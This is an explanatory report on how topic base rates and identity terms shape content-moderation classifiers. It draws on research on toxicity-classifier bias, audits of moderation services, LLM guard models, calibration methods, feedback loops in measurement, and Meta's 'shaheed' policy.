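An operator who still wants equal false positive rates would normally have to set a higher threshold on the riskier topic, but a topic prior in effect lowers it.

Suppose that 40 per cent of the alarming statements in the example are explicit threats, which are harmful 98 per cent of the time, and that the rest are harmful 68 per cent of the time. The operator keeps the 50 per cent threshold on the less risky topic and raises it to 90 per cent on the riskier one, so that the classifier removes only explicit threats there.

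| Riskier topic | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed | 400 | 16 |
| Harmful posts left up | 400 | 1,216 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.2% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 61% |
| Precision | 80% | 98% |

The false positive rate now matches the quieter topic's. This helps the people who wrote 384 harmless posts and those who wrote 816 harmful ones, but it hurts the people whom the harmful posts target or mislead. If the topic is a religion, it may both help and hurt many of its members, because they keep more of their own posts but also see more abuse.

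Other inequalities grow, with the false negative rate now three times as high on the riskier topic as on the quieter one, and precision no longer equal. A post with a 68 per cent chance of being harmful stays up on the riskier topic, even though a post with the same wording comes down on the quieter one. This violates individual fairness, just as a topic prior can. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* cites a proof by Pleiss and colleagues that calibrated scores can satisfy at most one constraint on error rates, so the operator could not expect to equalise the false negative rates as well.

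Making the classifier stricter on the quieter topic would also equalise the false positive rates, but hardly anyone would benefit. To raise that topic's rate to 5 per cent, the operator would have to remove 475 more harmless posts, most of them in plain language, and would catch only 20 more harmful ones.

The higher threshold on the riskier topic can be a good policy if wrongful removals there are especially bad. Sparing 384 harmless posts is worth leaving up 816 harmful ones if a wrongful removal is more than about 2.1 times as bad as a miss. An operator might reasonably think so when the same writers keep losing posts. In the earlier case of this kind, a wrongful removal counted as three times as bad as a miss and the threshold rose to 75 per cent, which would also leave up the posts with a 68 per cent chance of being harmful. The operator would then have raised the threshold because of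 how bad each kind of mistake is, which Long accepts as a reason, and the two false positive rates would match only by coincidence.

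## How trained classifiers treat topics and identity terms

A classifier can learn a topic prior from unbalanced training data even if its operator never sets one. Researchers documented this problem in toxicity classifiers in 2017 and have been trying to correct it since. Some of their remedies remove what the classifier has learned about a topic, while others make it use that information more accurately.

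### The sentence "I am a gay man"

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, studied classifiers trained on comments by Wikipedia's editors. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The researchers traced this to the 127,820 training comments, in which "gay" appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 per cent of all comments.

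Bayes' rule turns these figures into a base rate for each word. About 9.6 per cent of comments in a test set from the same source were toxic. Multiplying this by 3 and dividing by 0.5 gives roughly 58 per cent as the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic.

| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Implied base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
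| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A score of 58 per cent would have been reasonable on this data for a comment that contained "gay" and gave no other clue to its tone. But "I am a gay man" is plainly harmless, so the rest of the sentence should have outweighed the word. The training data contained too few harmless uses of "gay" for the classifiers to learn this.

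Dixon and colleagues added harmless sentences containing the affected words until the share of toxic comments among those with each word matched the share in the whole data set. For every 100 comments containing "gay", this takes about 500 extra harmless ones. They balanced short and long comments separately because toxic comments tend to be short. The 4,620 extra examples came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 of the examples and found that 99.5 per cent were harmless.

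They then tested the classifier on 77,000 simple sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting identity terms into templates. Their main measure compares each term's false positive rate with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = sum over all terms of |overall rate − rate for the term|

Zero would mean that every term had the same rate. The extra examples reduced this measure by 29 per cent, from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random sentences from Wikipedia increased it slightly, so extra data alone did not explain the improvement. False negative rates also became more equal. On ordinary comments, the chance that a random toxic comment scored higher than a random harmless one hardly changed (96.0 per cent before, 95.9 after).

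Rebalancing the training data removes topic information by teaching the classifier that comments about gay people are toxic no more often than other comments. This helps with clear statements, but scores for ambiguous ones may be too low if the topic does attract more abuse.

The original imbalance may not reflect real traffic either. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, explain that harmful posts make up no more than about 3 per cent of tweets, so researchers often search for slurs and contentious subjects to find enough examples. A classifier trained on the results can learn a base rate that came from somebody's search terms. (One of the experiments they survey found that where the text came from mattered more than how researchers had sampled it.)

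Chance also affects classifiers' decisions. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same language models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that sets their starting point. The decision depended on the seed for about 30 per cent of the test statements. This happened more often with text on LGBTQ topics than with text tagged as misogynistic or misandrist.

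### Measuring a shift in scores

A classifier can rank comments about a group almost perfectly and still score all of them too high. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed three measures that together reveal this. Each is the chance that a random harmless comment scores lower than a random harmful one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They differ in which comments they compare:

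- Subgroup AUC compares harmless and harmful comments about the same group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments about the group with harmful comments about anything else. A low value suggests false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC compares harmful comments about the group with harmless comments about anything else. A low value suggests misses.

The researchers applied them to two versions of Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had used the rebalancing method in version 6 but not in version 1. These results are for the template sentences.

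| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | Subgroup AUC, version 6 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In version 1, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to score higher than a harmful sentence about another group. But among sentences containing the word, version 1 ranked harmful ones above harmless ones almost perfectly. A topic prior produces the same pattern, because it doesn't change the order of sentences within a topic.

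The results were less encouraging on real comments. Borkan and colleagues collected 1.8 million comments from online forums, a data set now known as Civil Comments, and had people label the groups mentioned in 450,000 of them. Version 6 was better on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its examples, but little changed across all comments. Even on short comments, results did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no examples, such as black and Asian people.

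About 28 per cent of the comments that mentioned homosexuality were toxic, compared with 8 per cent overall. A low BPSN AUC on real comments therefore does not prove that a classifier is wrong, because even calibrated scores would be higher for ambiguous comments that mentioned homosexuality. Template sentences give clearer evidence of a fault because their wording leaves little doubt about whether they are harmful.

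### An audit of five moderation services

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial services still had these problems. They sent about five million queries to five services in 2024, using data sets in which half the items were hateful. ToxiGen consists mainly of machine-written statements that avoid slurs, Civil Comments has longer comments by people, and HateXplain has short posts with more explicit hate. Each cell gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

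| Service | ToxiGen | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% / 52% | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% |
| Google | 39% / 36% | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% |
| Microsoft | 16% / 64% | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% |
| OpenAI | 6% / 33% | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% |
| Perspective API | 1% / 75% | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% |

The services tended to flag too much harmless speech about black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss too much hate aimed at disabled, Asian and Latin American people. Google's service made the largest errors. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people. Half of the 400 were hateful, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. For some groups, its false positive rate reached 99 per cent.

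Part of this result may come from the audit's method. For each service, the auditors chose the harm categories that fitted each data set and took the highest score among them. The categories they list for Google include "religion and belief" and "health", which describe subjects rather than harms. If the audit counted these scores, a harmless remark about Judaism or disability would have looked like a false positive for hate. That would also explain why Google's scores barely changed when Hartmann and colleagues swapped "Muslim" for "Christian", a result they found hard to reconcile with the others.

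The evidence on the other services does not depend on those categories. The auditors measured how much each word contributed to a wrong decision, and words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the largest contributors to false positives. In a sample of errors that the auditors read, harmless mentions of a group accounted for a share of false positives that ranged from 6 per cent for Perspective to 27 per cent for Microsoft. Other false positives came from people who were condemning hate or using reclaimed slurs.

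Relying on these words also makes classifiers miss hateful statements, because writers can avoid the words. One ToxiGen statement ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming a race. Between 19 and 28 per cent of the misses in the sample were implicit hate of this kind, and cheerful words such as "lucky" made misses more likely. A word-based prior therefore causes these misses as well as false flags on harmless writers who name a group.

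The training data probably explains much of this. In HateXplain, 85 per cent of the sentences containing one of the audit's neutral identity terms had a hate label, as did 97 per cent of those containing terms about Muslims. A classifier trained on such data has few examples of harmless use to learn from.

### General models and guard models

Many operators now use language models as moderators. Hu's 2026 benchmark compares general-purpose models with guard models, which developers train specifically to detect harmful content. The six general models in the main comparison flagged an average of 33 per cent of harmless items, excluding a set of questions about everyday morality. All four guard models had lower false positive rates. Their average calibration error was also lower, at 0.13 on tests that did not overlap with their training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

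Some guard models missed many harmful items, however. Llama Guard 3 missed 35 per cent and ShieldGemma missed 50 per cent. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four kinds of harm, so many of its misses were content that its developers did not design it to detect.

Small choices can affect whether a model mainly flags too much or too little. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 per cent of harmless items and missed 8 per cent of harmful ones, while a version with additional training in reasoning flagged 17 per cent and missed 21 per cent. In four of 12 tests, swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt switched a model from mainly flagging too much to mainly flagging too little, or the reverse.

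Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but not Gemma-2-9B, flagged a harmless remark that coming out to one's parents had been hard but freeing. OLMo-2-7B passed a statement that public schools should exclude disabled children. Hu gives no error rates by group, so it isn't clear whether guard models' lower false positive rates extend to harmless comments about groups that often face abuse. The general models in the main comparison are also small and open, and much stronger ones now exist.

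### What fairer training costs

In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained a small language model on Civil Comments in three ways:

- Standard training minimises the average error.
- Reweighting gives comments from rare groups more influence. It aims to give every combination of group and label the same total weight, up to a cap, so it removes most of the difference in base rates between groups.
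- Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) keeps increasing the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the scores and the actual share of toxic comments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The group results are for comments that mention white people, where the model made the most errors.

| | Standard | Reweighting | Group DRO |
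|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one | 0.940 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Calibration error, all comments | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| Additional calibration error for the group | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments about the group scored above 0.9 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |

Standard training gave excellent average results, but the classifier was significantly less well calibrated on comments about every group tested. Reweighting made it better at scoring harmless comments about these groups below harmful comments on other topics, but worse at catching harmful comments about the groups. It also tripled the extra calibration error on comments about the groups. Group DRO made calibration error nearly equal across groups, mainly by making it much larger on other comments. Neither method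 made the classifier better at separating harmful from harmless comments within a group, so both shifted scores between topics without improving how it judged content.

Reweighting and Group DRO also created confident errors. A comment saying that police shoot white people about half as often as black people was labelled harmless, but it scored 0.68 after standard training, 0.99 after reweighting and 0.98 with Group DRO. A platform that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would have kept the comment under standard training and deleted it under the other two.

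Surana then tried to correct the scores after training. Rescaling them all with one number changed nothing, although it had greatly improved the general models in Hu's benchmark. Those models were generally overconfident, whereas Surana's standard model was already calibrated overall and its remaining errors differed by group. Separate thresholds for each group barely helped with comments about white people and widened the gap in error rates for comments about Muslims from 9.3 to 11.2 percentage points. A few harmless comments had scores as high as toxic ones, so no threshold could separate them.

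Abstention, which passes the least confident decisions to a human reviewer, cut the standard model's overall error rate from 5.35 to 0.75 per cent when the model decided only the 70 per cent of comments it was most confident about. But the error rate for comments about white people was still 11 points higher than for comments that mentioned no group, because the model was confident in many of those mistakes and so never passed them to a reviewer. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as the model passed on more decisions.

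Abstention sends uncertain decisions to reviewers but doesn't remove or correct the topic information in the classifier. It also relies on confidence scores that the topic may already have distorted. An operator could also send reviewers a random sample of confident decisions on each topic.

Surana considers reweighting the more defensible of the two fairness methods in practice, but standard training followed by a more precise correction looks better for an operator that uses scores as probabilities. The results come from one small model. Some groups also had few test comments (83 mentioned Jewish people), so Group DRO may leave calibration gaps too small for this test to detect.

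### Correcting many groups at once

The program that Tax and colleagues built at Meta makes corrections of this more precise kind. It aims for multicalibration, which requires scores to be accurate for every group within every range of scores. If a harmful case counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the condition is

average of (outcome − score) ≈ 0, for each group and each range of scores

Suppose only half of the posts about a war that score between 0.6 and 0.7 are harmful, while those that score below 0.1 are harmful as often as their scores indicate. Multicalibration would lower the first set of scores and leave the second unchanged, whereas a topic prior would shift both.

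Earlier methods needed someone to list the groups. Meta's program needs only a list of features, such as a user's age and country, and looks for combinations of them where the scores are wrong:

1. It trains a set of decision trees to predict the outcome from the features and the model's current score.
2. It uses the trees to correct the scores.
3. It repeats the process with the corrected scores, since fixing one region can create errors in another.
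4. It stops when another round would make predictions worse on data it has set aside.

If even the first round makes predictions worse, the program keeps the original scores. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, which fits a single curve to all of a model's scores, on 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 other models, it reduced calibration error for 86 per cent and improved a measure of precision and recall for 77 per cent. It now produces more than a million predictions a second, which the researchers believe is the largest use of multicalibration so far.

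The published results don't show how well the method works for moderation. If an operator included topic among the features, the method would still use topic information, but more accurately. People who favour content-only judgement could therefore object that the same words may still get different scores on different topics. The method also gives the same corrected score to any two statements with the same original score and features, even if one is a threat and the other is a news report quoting it.

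### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will close Perspective API on 31 December 2026. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Researchers used it to measure toxicity in online discussion in 50 of those papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

After the closure, nobody will be able to check those results by rescoring the texts. Results were already difficult to compare because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving researchers versions to cite. When one team rescored a standard set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to harmless and 232 changed the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models.

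Many studies also treated the scores as if they showed how common toxicity was, but Jigsaw had normalised them to data that was half toxic. Even if a score of 0.9 were a correct probability for that data, it would correspond to a probability of only about 44 per cent in Civil Comments, where 8 per cent of comments are toxic.

The classifier's associations may persist in other systems after it is retired. Developers used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data. Perspective flagged too much LGBTQ content and African-American English, so the filtering removed too much of both. Other researchers trained new classifiers on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate them, so a classifier that reproduced Perspective's mistakes could score well.

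*Bye Bye Perspective API* comes with an archive of scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets. The archive preserves a baseline for comparison, but researchers can't use it to test how changing a word in a comment affects its score, which is how they find many of these biases. For new work, the paper recommends human labels where possible, or calibrated open models with clear version numbers. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities.

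## Can topic base rates be measured, and do they last?

The examples so far have given each topic's base rate. A real operator has to choose which statements to count and label enough of them to get a reliable figure. Even an accurate figure may not last, because people change what they post when a platform acts on it.

### One statement, several base rates

Suppose a newspaper posts a report about a preacher's reaction to an air strike on a mosque. The report belongs with posts about religion, posts about Islam, posts about war, and news reports. Each of these groups has its own rate of harmful posts, and the rules of probability do not determine which rate to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn described it in 1876 with the example of a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, whose chance of reaching sixty-one depends on which of countless groups we place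 him in.

The base rates below are invented, and the post's wording has a likelihood ratio of 20 in every group.

| Group | Base rate | Chance that the post is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| News reports | 0.5% | 9% |
| Religion | 2% | 29% |
| Islam | 8% | 63% |
| The war | 12% | 73% |

With a 50 per cent threshold, the operator would remove the post if its topic was labelled as Islam or the war, and keep it if the topic was labelled as religion or news.

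The narrowest group, here news reports about Islam and the war, has the earlier problem of too few examples. If the operator had labelled only 40 of these reports and found none harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 7 per cent, which would give this post a 60 per cent chance of being harmful.

A better approach is to test different ways of grouping posts. The operator labels a fresh random sample, predicts the labels using each one, and keeps whichever predicts best. In this example, knowing that the post is a news report might well improve the prediction more than knowing its topic. The operator can also use several groups at once, as Meta's correction program does. But such a test measures only accuracy, so it can't resolve the objection that grouping posts by religion is a form of profiling.

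Operators may not notice that they are making this choice, because it is often built into their software. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), a study of the notes that users of X write to correct posts, assigned topics by matching notes to word lists and training a classifier to find similar notes. As a check, it also used a language model to pick exactly one topic for each note, so a note about both Islam and a war had to count as one or the other.

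A base rate also depends on the policy that defines harm. In a test collection of 50,000 posts in *Case as Judge* (2026), a policy change gives 10,000 posts a different label. A topic's base rate can therefore change as soon as the policy does, even if people keep posting the same things.

### Recorded harm depends on where reviewers look

If a platform mostly reviews posts it already suspects, its records partly reflect its own suspicions. In the invented example below, an operator can review 1,000 posts a round, split between posts about a war and posts about a sport. Each topic has 10,000 posts a round, and 5 per cent of the war posts and 6 per cent of the sport posts are harmful. The operator doesn't know these rates and starts by reviewing more war posts. After each round, it moves 100 reviews to whichever topic had more recorded violations.

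| Round | War posts reviewed | Sport posts reviewed | War violations recorded | Sport violations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 35 | 18 |
| 3 | 800 | 200 | 40 | 12 |

By the third round, the war has more than three times as many recorded violations, although the sport has more harmful posts.

Dividing violations by posts reviewed gives the correct rates here (40 out of 800 and 12 out of 200) only because the reviewers picked posts at random within each topic. If they had started with the most suspicious posts, both rates would be too high, probably by different amounts.

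Random audits solve this problem. The operator could reserve 100 reviews per topic in each round for posts chosen at random. After ten rounds, it would expect to find about 50 harmful war posts and 60 harmful sport posts. That is enough to show that war posts aren't harmful three times as often as sport posts, though it would take roughly 10,000 audited posts per topic to show reliably that sport posts are harmful more often. The audits have to include posts that no classifier flagged. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) warns that researchers commonly check only flagged records, which can miss the errors that matter most.

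*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proved that a similar loop can arise when police use crime records to decide where to patrol. In its model, an officer chooses between two areas by drawing a coloured ball from an urn. The officer puts the ball back and, after discovering a crime, adds another of the same colour. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so it doesn't show that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10 and 11 per cent, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

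Crimes that residents report reduce this effect, because they enter the records no matter where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area 46 per cent of patrols, close to its 48 per cent share of crime. If reports have only a tenth of the weight, the area gets 38 per cent. User reports could help platforms in the same way if people are equally ready to report harm on every topic.

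The evidence on real cities comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues describe one by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, who combined Oakland's crime records with public health data on drug use. In it, the policing software PredPol repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved away from the true rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback loops in Baltimore too, but when it used all crime records, patrols mostly concentrated in white neighbourhoods. An operator therefore can't assume it knows which topics a feedback loop will penalise.

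An operator without random audits can still learn something from its records. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that people who report posts or appeal against removals are not typical, so their complaints can't be used to estimate error rates. Complaints can set limits, however, because each confirmed report of a harmful post is a known miss, no matter how many others went unreported. If an operator assumes that 100 of 10,000 posts on a topic are harmful and has already confirmed 200, its prior is too low. Such records are much less use for showing that a prior is too high, which is the error that costs harmless writers their posts. (The paper is theoretical, and its three authors, who work at Meta, have not tested the method on a platform's data.)

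### Finding enough harmful examples

Measuring a base rate by random sampling takes many labels when harm is rare. Liu (2019) reports in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* that uniform samples of YouTube videos usually contained no violations of the rarer policies. Getting within 20 per cent of the true rate takes about 100 harmful examples, so a topic with a base rate of 0.1 per cent would need about 100,000 labels.

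YouTube solved this by sampling suspicious videos more often and giving each one less weight. A video that is ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much. This avoids the error in the war and sport example because every video has some chance of being chosen and YouTube knows what that chance is.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy area, it can typically detect a weekly change of 5 to 6.5 per cent in the rate of violations. The same sample also gives separate rates by country or part of the site, and could presumably give them by topic. A large company can therefore measure base rates well if it is willing to pay for it. But Pinterest measures the share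 of views that go to harmful content, while a topic prior depends on the share of posts that are harmful. Pinterest's rates were also only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, which is a reason not to rely on reports alone.

A language model does most of Pinterest's labelling, and even a very accurate one can distort a low base rate. Suppose 100 of 100,000 items are harmful. A labeller that catches all of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest will report about 200, twice the true number. An operator that knows the labeller's error rates can correct for this:

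true rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimated false positive rate. If the measured rate is 0.19 per cent and recall is 90 per cent, the true rate is 0.10 per cent with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, but 0.16 per cent with a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent. To use this formula by topic, the operator would need to know how often the labeller errs on each topic.

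More data doesn't necessarily make an estimate more accurate. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) simulated audits of patterns in online conversations, using AI labels adjusted to match human ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value in 21 per cent of audits with 250 human labels but in only 5 per cent with 8,000, because the extra labels made the estimates more precise without making them correct.

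### Who applies the label

Human labels are the usual standard for checking an AI labeller, but people disagree about what is harmful. *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analysed ratings that 16,221 people in the US gave to 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five people rated each comment, and their agreement was low (0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement). When raters disagreed about a comment, women had a 33 per cent chance of wanting it removed and men 30 per cent, after adjusting for other characteristics. The chance was 39 per cent for Asian raters and 35 per cent for Black raters, both higher than for white raters.

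These differences are modest, and the way an operator turns ratings into labels can matter more. Raters wanted the comment removed in 15 per cent of all ratings and said it depended on the context in 27 per cent. Counting both answers as harmful would raise the rate from 15 to 43 per cent. The number of raters who must agree matters too. If five raters each had an independent 30 per cent chance of calling a comment harmful, a majority would do so for 16 per cent of comments, and at least one would for 83 per cent.

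Chen and Lee also simulated teams of 20 moderators, with one randomly chosen member deciding on each comment. Moderation reduced the toxicity women perceived by 22.5 per cent when men made up 10 per cent of the team, but by only 12 per cent when men made up 90 per cent. Black users were the least protected group under almost every mix of moderators. If labellers overlook much of what Black users find toxic, topics where such comments are common may get base rates that are too low, and a classifier that uses those rates will be too lenient on those topics. The study did not test this. Its comments also can't be used to estimate how common toxicity is, because the researchers who collected them deliberately included many that were likely to be toxic or disputed.

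### When acting on a rate changes it

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 posts on a topic are harmful, and the operator makes its classifier stricter. If 30 per cent of the harmless posts disappear because their writers give up, but only 10 per cent of the harmful ones do, the base rate rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. An operator that updates its prior will then become stricter still. If those percentages are swapped, the rate falls to about 8 per cent. The outcome depends on which writers are easier to discourage, and people who are paid to spread propaganda may well persist longer than people who only want to discuss the news.

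*Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) simulated users who learn from how a platform enforces its rules. Productive content became less common, and the share of dangerous content rose from 20 to about 22 per cent. The effect was small, and simulated users may not behave like real ones, but the result suggests that enforcement can fail to lower a base rate.

People who write harmful posts can also disguise their subject. If 600 of the 1,000 harmful posts move to a topic with a low prior, the original topic's rate falls to about 4 per cent, although the platform has as much harmful content as before. The classifier then treats the 600 posts more leniently. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a similar argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, that predictive policing may increase crime in areas that get less attention.

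Liu warns that people who upload harmful videos may switch to ones that are harder for classifiers to detect. He recommends giving old data less weight and choosing part of every sample without using the classifier's scores. There is some evidence that AI users disguise what they are doing too, since all five scientists in Anthropic's case studies had hidden the purpose of their work. Rates can also change for reasons unrelated to enforcement. A base rate measured during a quiet month of a war may be badly out of date by the time fighting resumes and a platform such as Meta considers emergency thresholds.

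In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury modelled a self-fulfilling expectation of the kind Kenneth Arrow had described. In their model, two groups are equally able to acquire a skill, but employers see only an imperfect test of it and demand a higher score from the group they believe is less skilled.

| | Trusted group | Distrusted group |
|---|---|---|
| Share that employers expect to be skilled | 70% | 30% |
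| Chance that a skilled worker gets the job | 90% | 30% |
| Chance that an unskilled worker gets the job | 40% | 5% |
| Increase in that chance from training | 50 points | 25 points |
| Value of training, if the job is worth $10,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

Suppose, using invented figures, that training costs less than $5,000 for 70 per cent of workers in each group and less than $2,500 for 30 per cent. Then 70 per cent of the trusted group and 30 per cent of the distrusted group will train, as employers expected. The employers' statistics are accurate, but the groups differ only because employers expected them to.

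Something similar could happen to a topic if careful writing takes effort. A writer who expects a classifier to remove posts about a war has less reason to check a claim or add context to a quotation. The comparison is weaker for people who intend to cause harm, since they are not trying to be careful. Coate and Loury also found that requiring employers to hire both groups at the same rate does not always break the cycle, because workers who expect an easier standard may train less. By analogy, a more lenient classifier might not improve the posts on a topic if it also lets careless ones through.

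### How often to check risky accounts

Some moderation involves checking the same accounts repeatedly. William Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, showed that checking people in proportion to their risk finds a rare offender no faster than choosing them at random. He was writing about airport screening, but the same mathematics applies to accounts.

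Suppose exactly one of n accounts is harmful, and pᵢ is the probability that it is account i. The platform repeatedly picks an account to check, choosing account i with probability qᵢ each time, and keeps no record of past checks.

1. If account i is the harmful one, the platform needs 1/qᵢ checks on average to find it.
2. Averaging over all the accounts gives an expected number of checks of Σ pᵢ/qᵢ.
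3. If every account is equally likely to be picked, qᵢ is 1/n and the sum is n. If the platform picks accounts in proportion to their risk, qᵢ equals pᵢ, every term is 1 and the sum is again n.
4. To find the minimum, add the constraint that the qᵢ sum to 1, using a multiplier λ, and set the derivative for each qᵢ to zero. This gives −pᵢ/qᵢ² + λ = 0, so qᵢ must be proportional to √pᵢ.

The expected number of checks is then (Σ √pᵢ)², which is never more than n. An account with nine times the risk should therefore get three times as many checks.

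The table applies this to 1,000 accounts, one of which is harmful. 100 accounts post on a risky topic, and each of them is nine times as likely to be the harmful one as each of the other 900. The third column shows the results if the prior is wrong and the topic makes no difference.

| How the platform picks accounts | Average checks needed | Average checks needed if the prior is wrong | Checks per account on the risky topic, if the prior is right |
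|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,000 | 1,640 | 5 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 800 | 1,120 | 2 |

Picking accounts in proportion to risk wastes checks because it keeps returning to the same harmless ones. The square-root rule is faster, burdens those accounts less and loses less if the prior is wrong. That last advantage matters when topic base rates are as uncertain as these examples suggest.

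A platform that keeps records can do better by checking every account once, starting with the riskiest. In this example, it would find the harmful account after about 300 checks on average. But one check may not be enough, since an account that was harmless yesterday may post something harmful today, and a reviewer may miss a violation. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* extends the rule to checks that detect a harmful account only with probability sᵢ, making qᵢ proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ). Accounts whose harm is harder to detect should therefore get more checks.

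The rule is less useful for single posts. Software can score every post, so platforms usually don't need to pick posts at random. If reviewers have time for only some posts, the platform can rank them and record which ones have been reviewed. A post's text also stays the same unless somebody edits it, so a second review mainly helps catch the first reviewer's mistakes.

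## What happened when Meta acted on a word and a region

For years Meta removed any post it found that used the Arabic word "shaheed" for somebody on its list of dangerous people. In October 2023 it also began hiding comments from the Palestinian territories on weaker evidence than it required elsewhere. Under both policies, how Meta treated a statement depended on what it believed about similar statements. Neither policy used a topic base rate in the strict sense, since one concerned a word and the other a place.

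### The ban on "shaheed"

"Shaheed" is usually translated as "martyr", but people also use the word for those who die in accidents, wars and natural disasters, and some Muslim communities use it as a first name. Meta keeps an unpublished list of dangerous organisations and individuals, which draws on US government lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. It treated calling anyone on the list "shaheed" as praise and removed the content. It did not apply its usual exceptions for news reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation, and each removal brought a severe strike, which can quickly lead to suspension.

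Meta thought the word probably caused more removals than any other word or phrase. It also admitted removing posts that were not meant as praise, particularly posts by Arabic speakers. It began to reconsider the rule in 2020 but could not settle on a new one. In 2023 it consulted the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but which makes its own decisions.

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, concluded that the ban restricted far too much speech. Under the ban, Meta would remove a complaint about potholes if the road's name called a listed person "shaheed". It would also remove a human rights worker's post that used the word while condemning a government for executing a listed person without trial. The Board was especially concerned about journalists in places where listed groups fight or govern. It also objected that the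 burden fell mainly on Arabic speakers and Muslims. It thought the ban made mistakes about unlisted people more likely as well, because it discouraged reviewers from considering context.

The ban treated every such post as certain to be harmful, regardless of what else it said. Nobody has published the percentage that were actually harmful. After the attacks of 7 October 2023, the Board commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two supported Hamas. Nearly all the others described Palestinian casualties without mentioning any listed person or group. The study could not include posts that Meta had already removed, so it doesn't give the rate for posts about listed people, but it suggests that the word alone is very weak evidence of support for terrorism.

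### Removal only with signals of violence

The Board proposed that Meta should remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if the post broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement that someone intends to use or carry a weapon, or that others should
- a reference to an event on Meta's list, such as a terrorist attack

Even then, the exceptions for reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation would apply. Meta had suggested six signals, but the Board rejected some, such as military language, as too broad.

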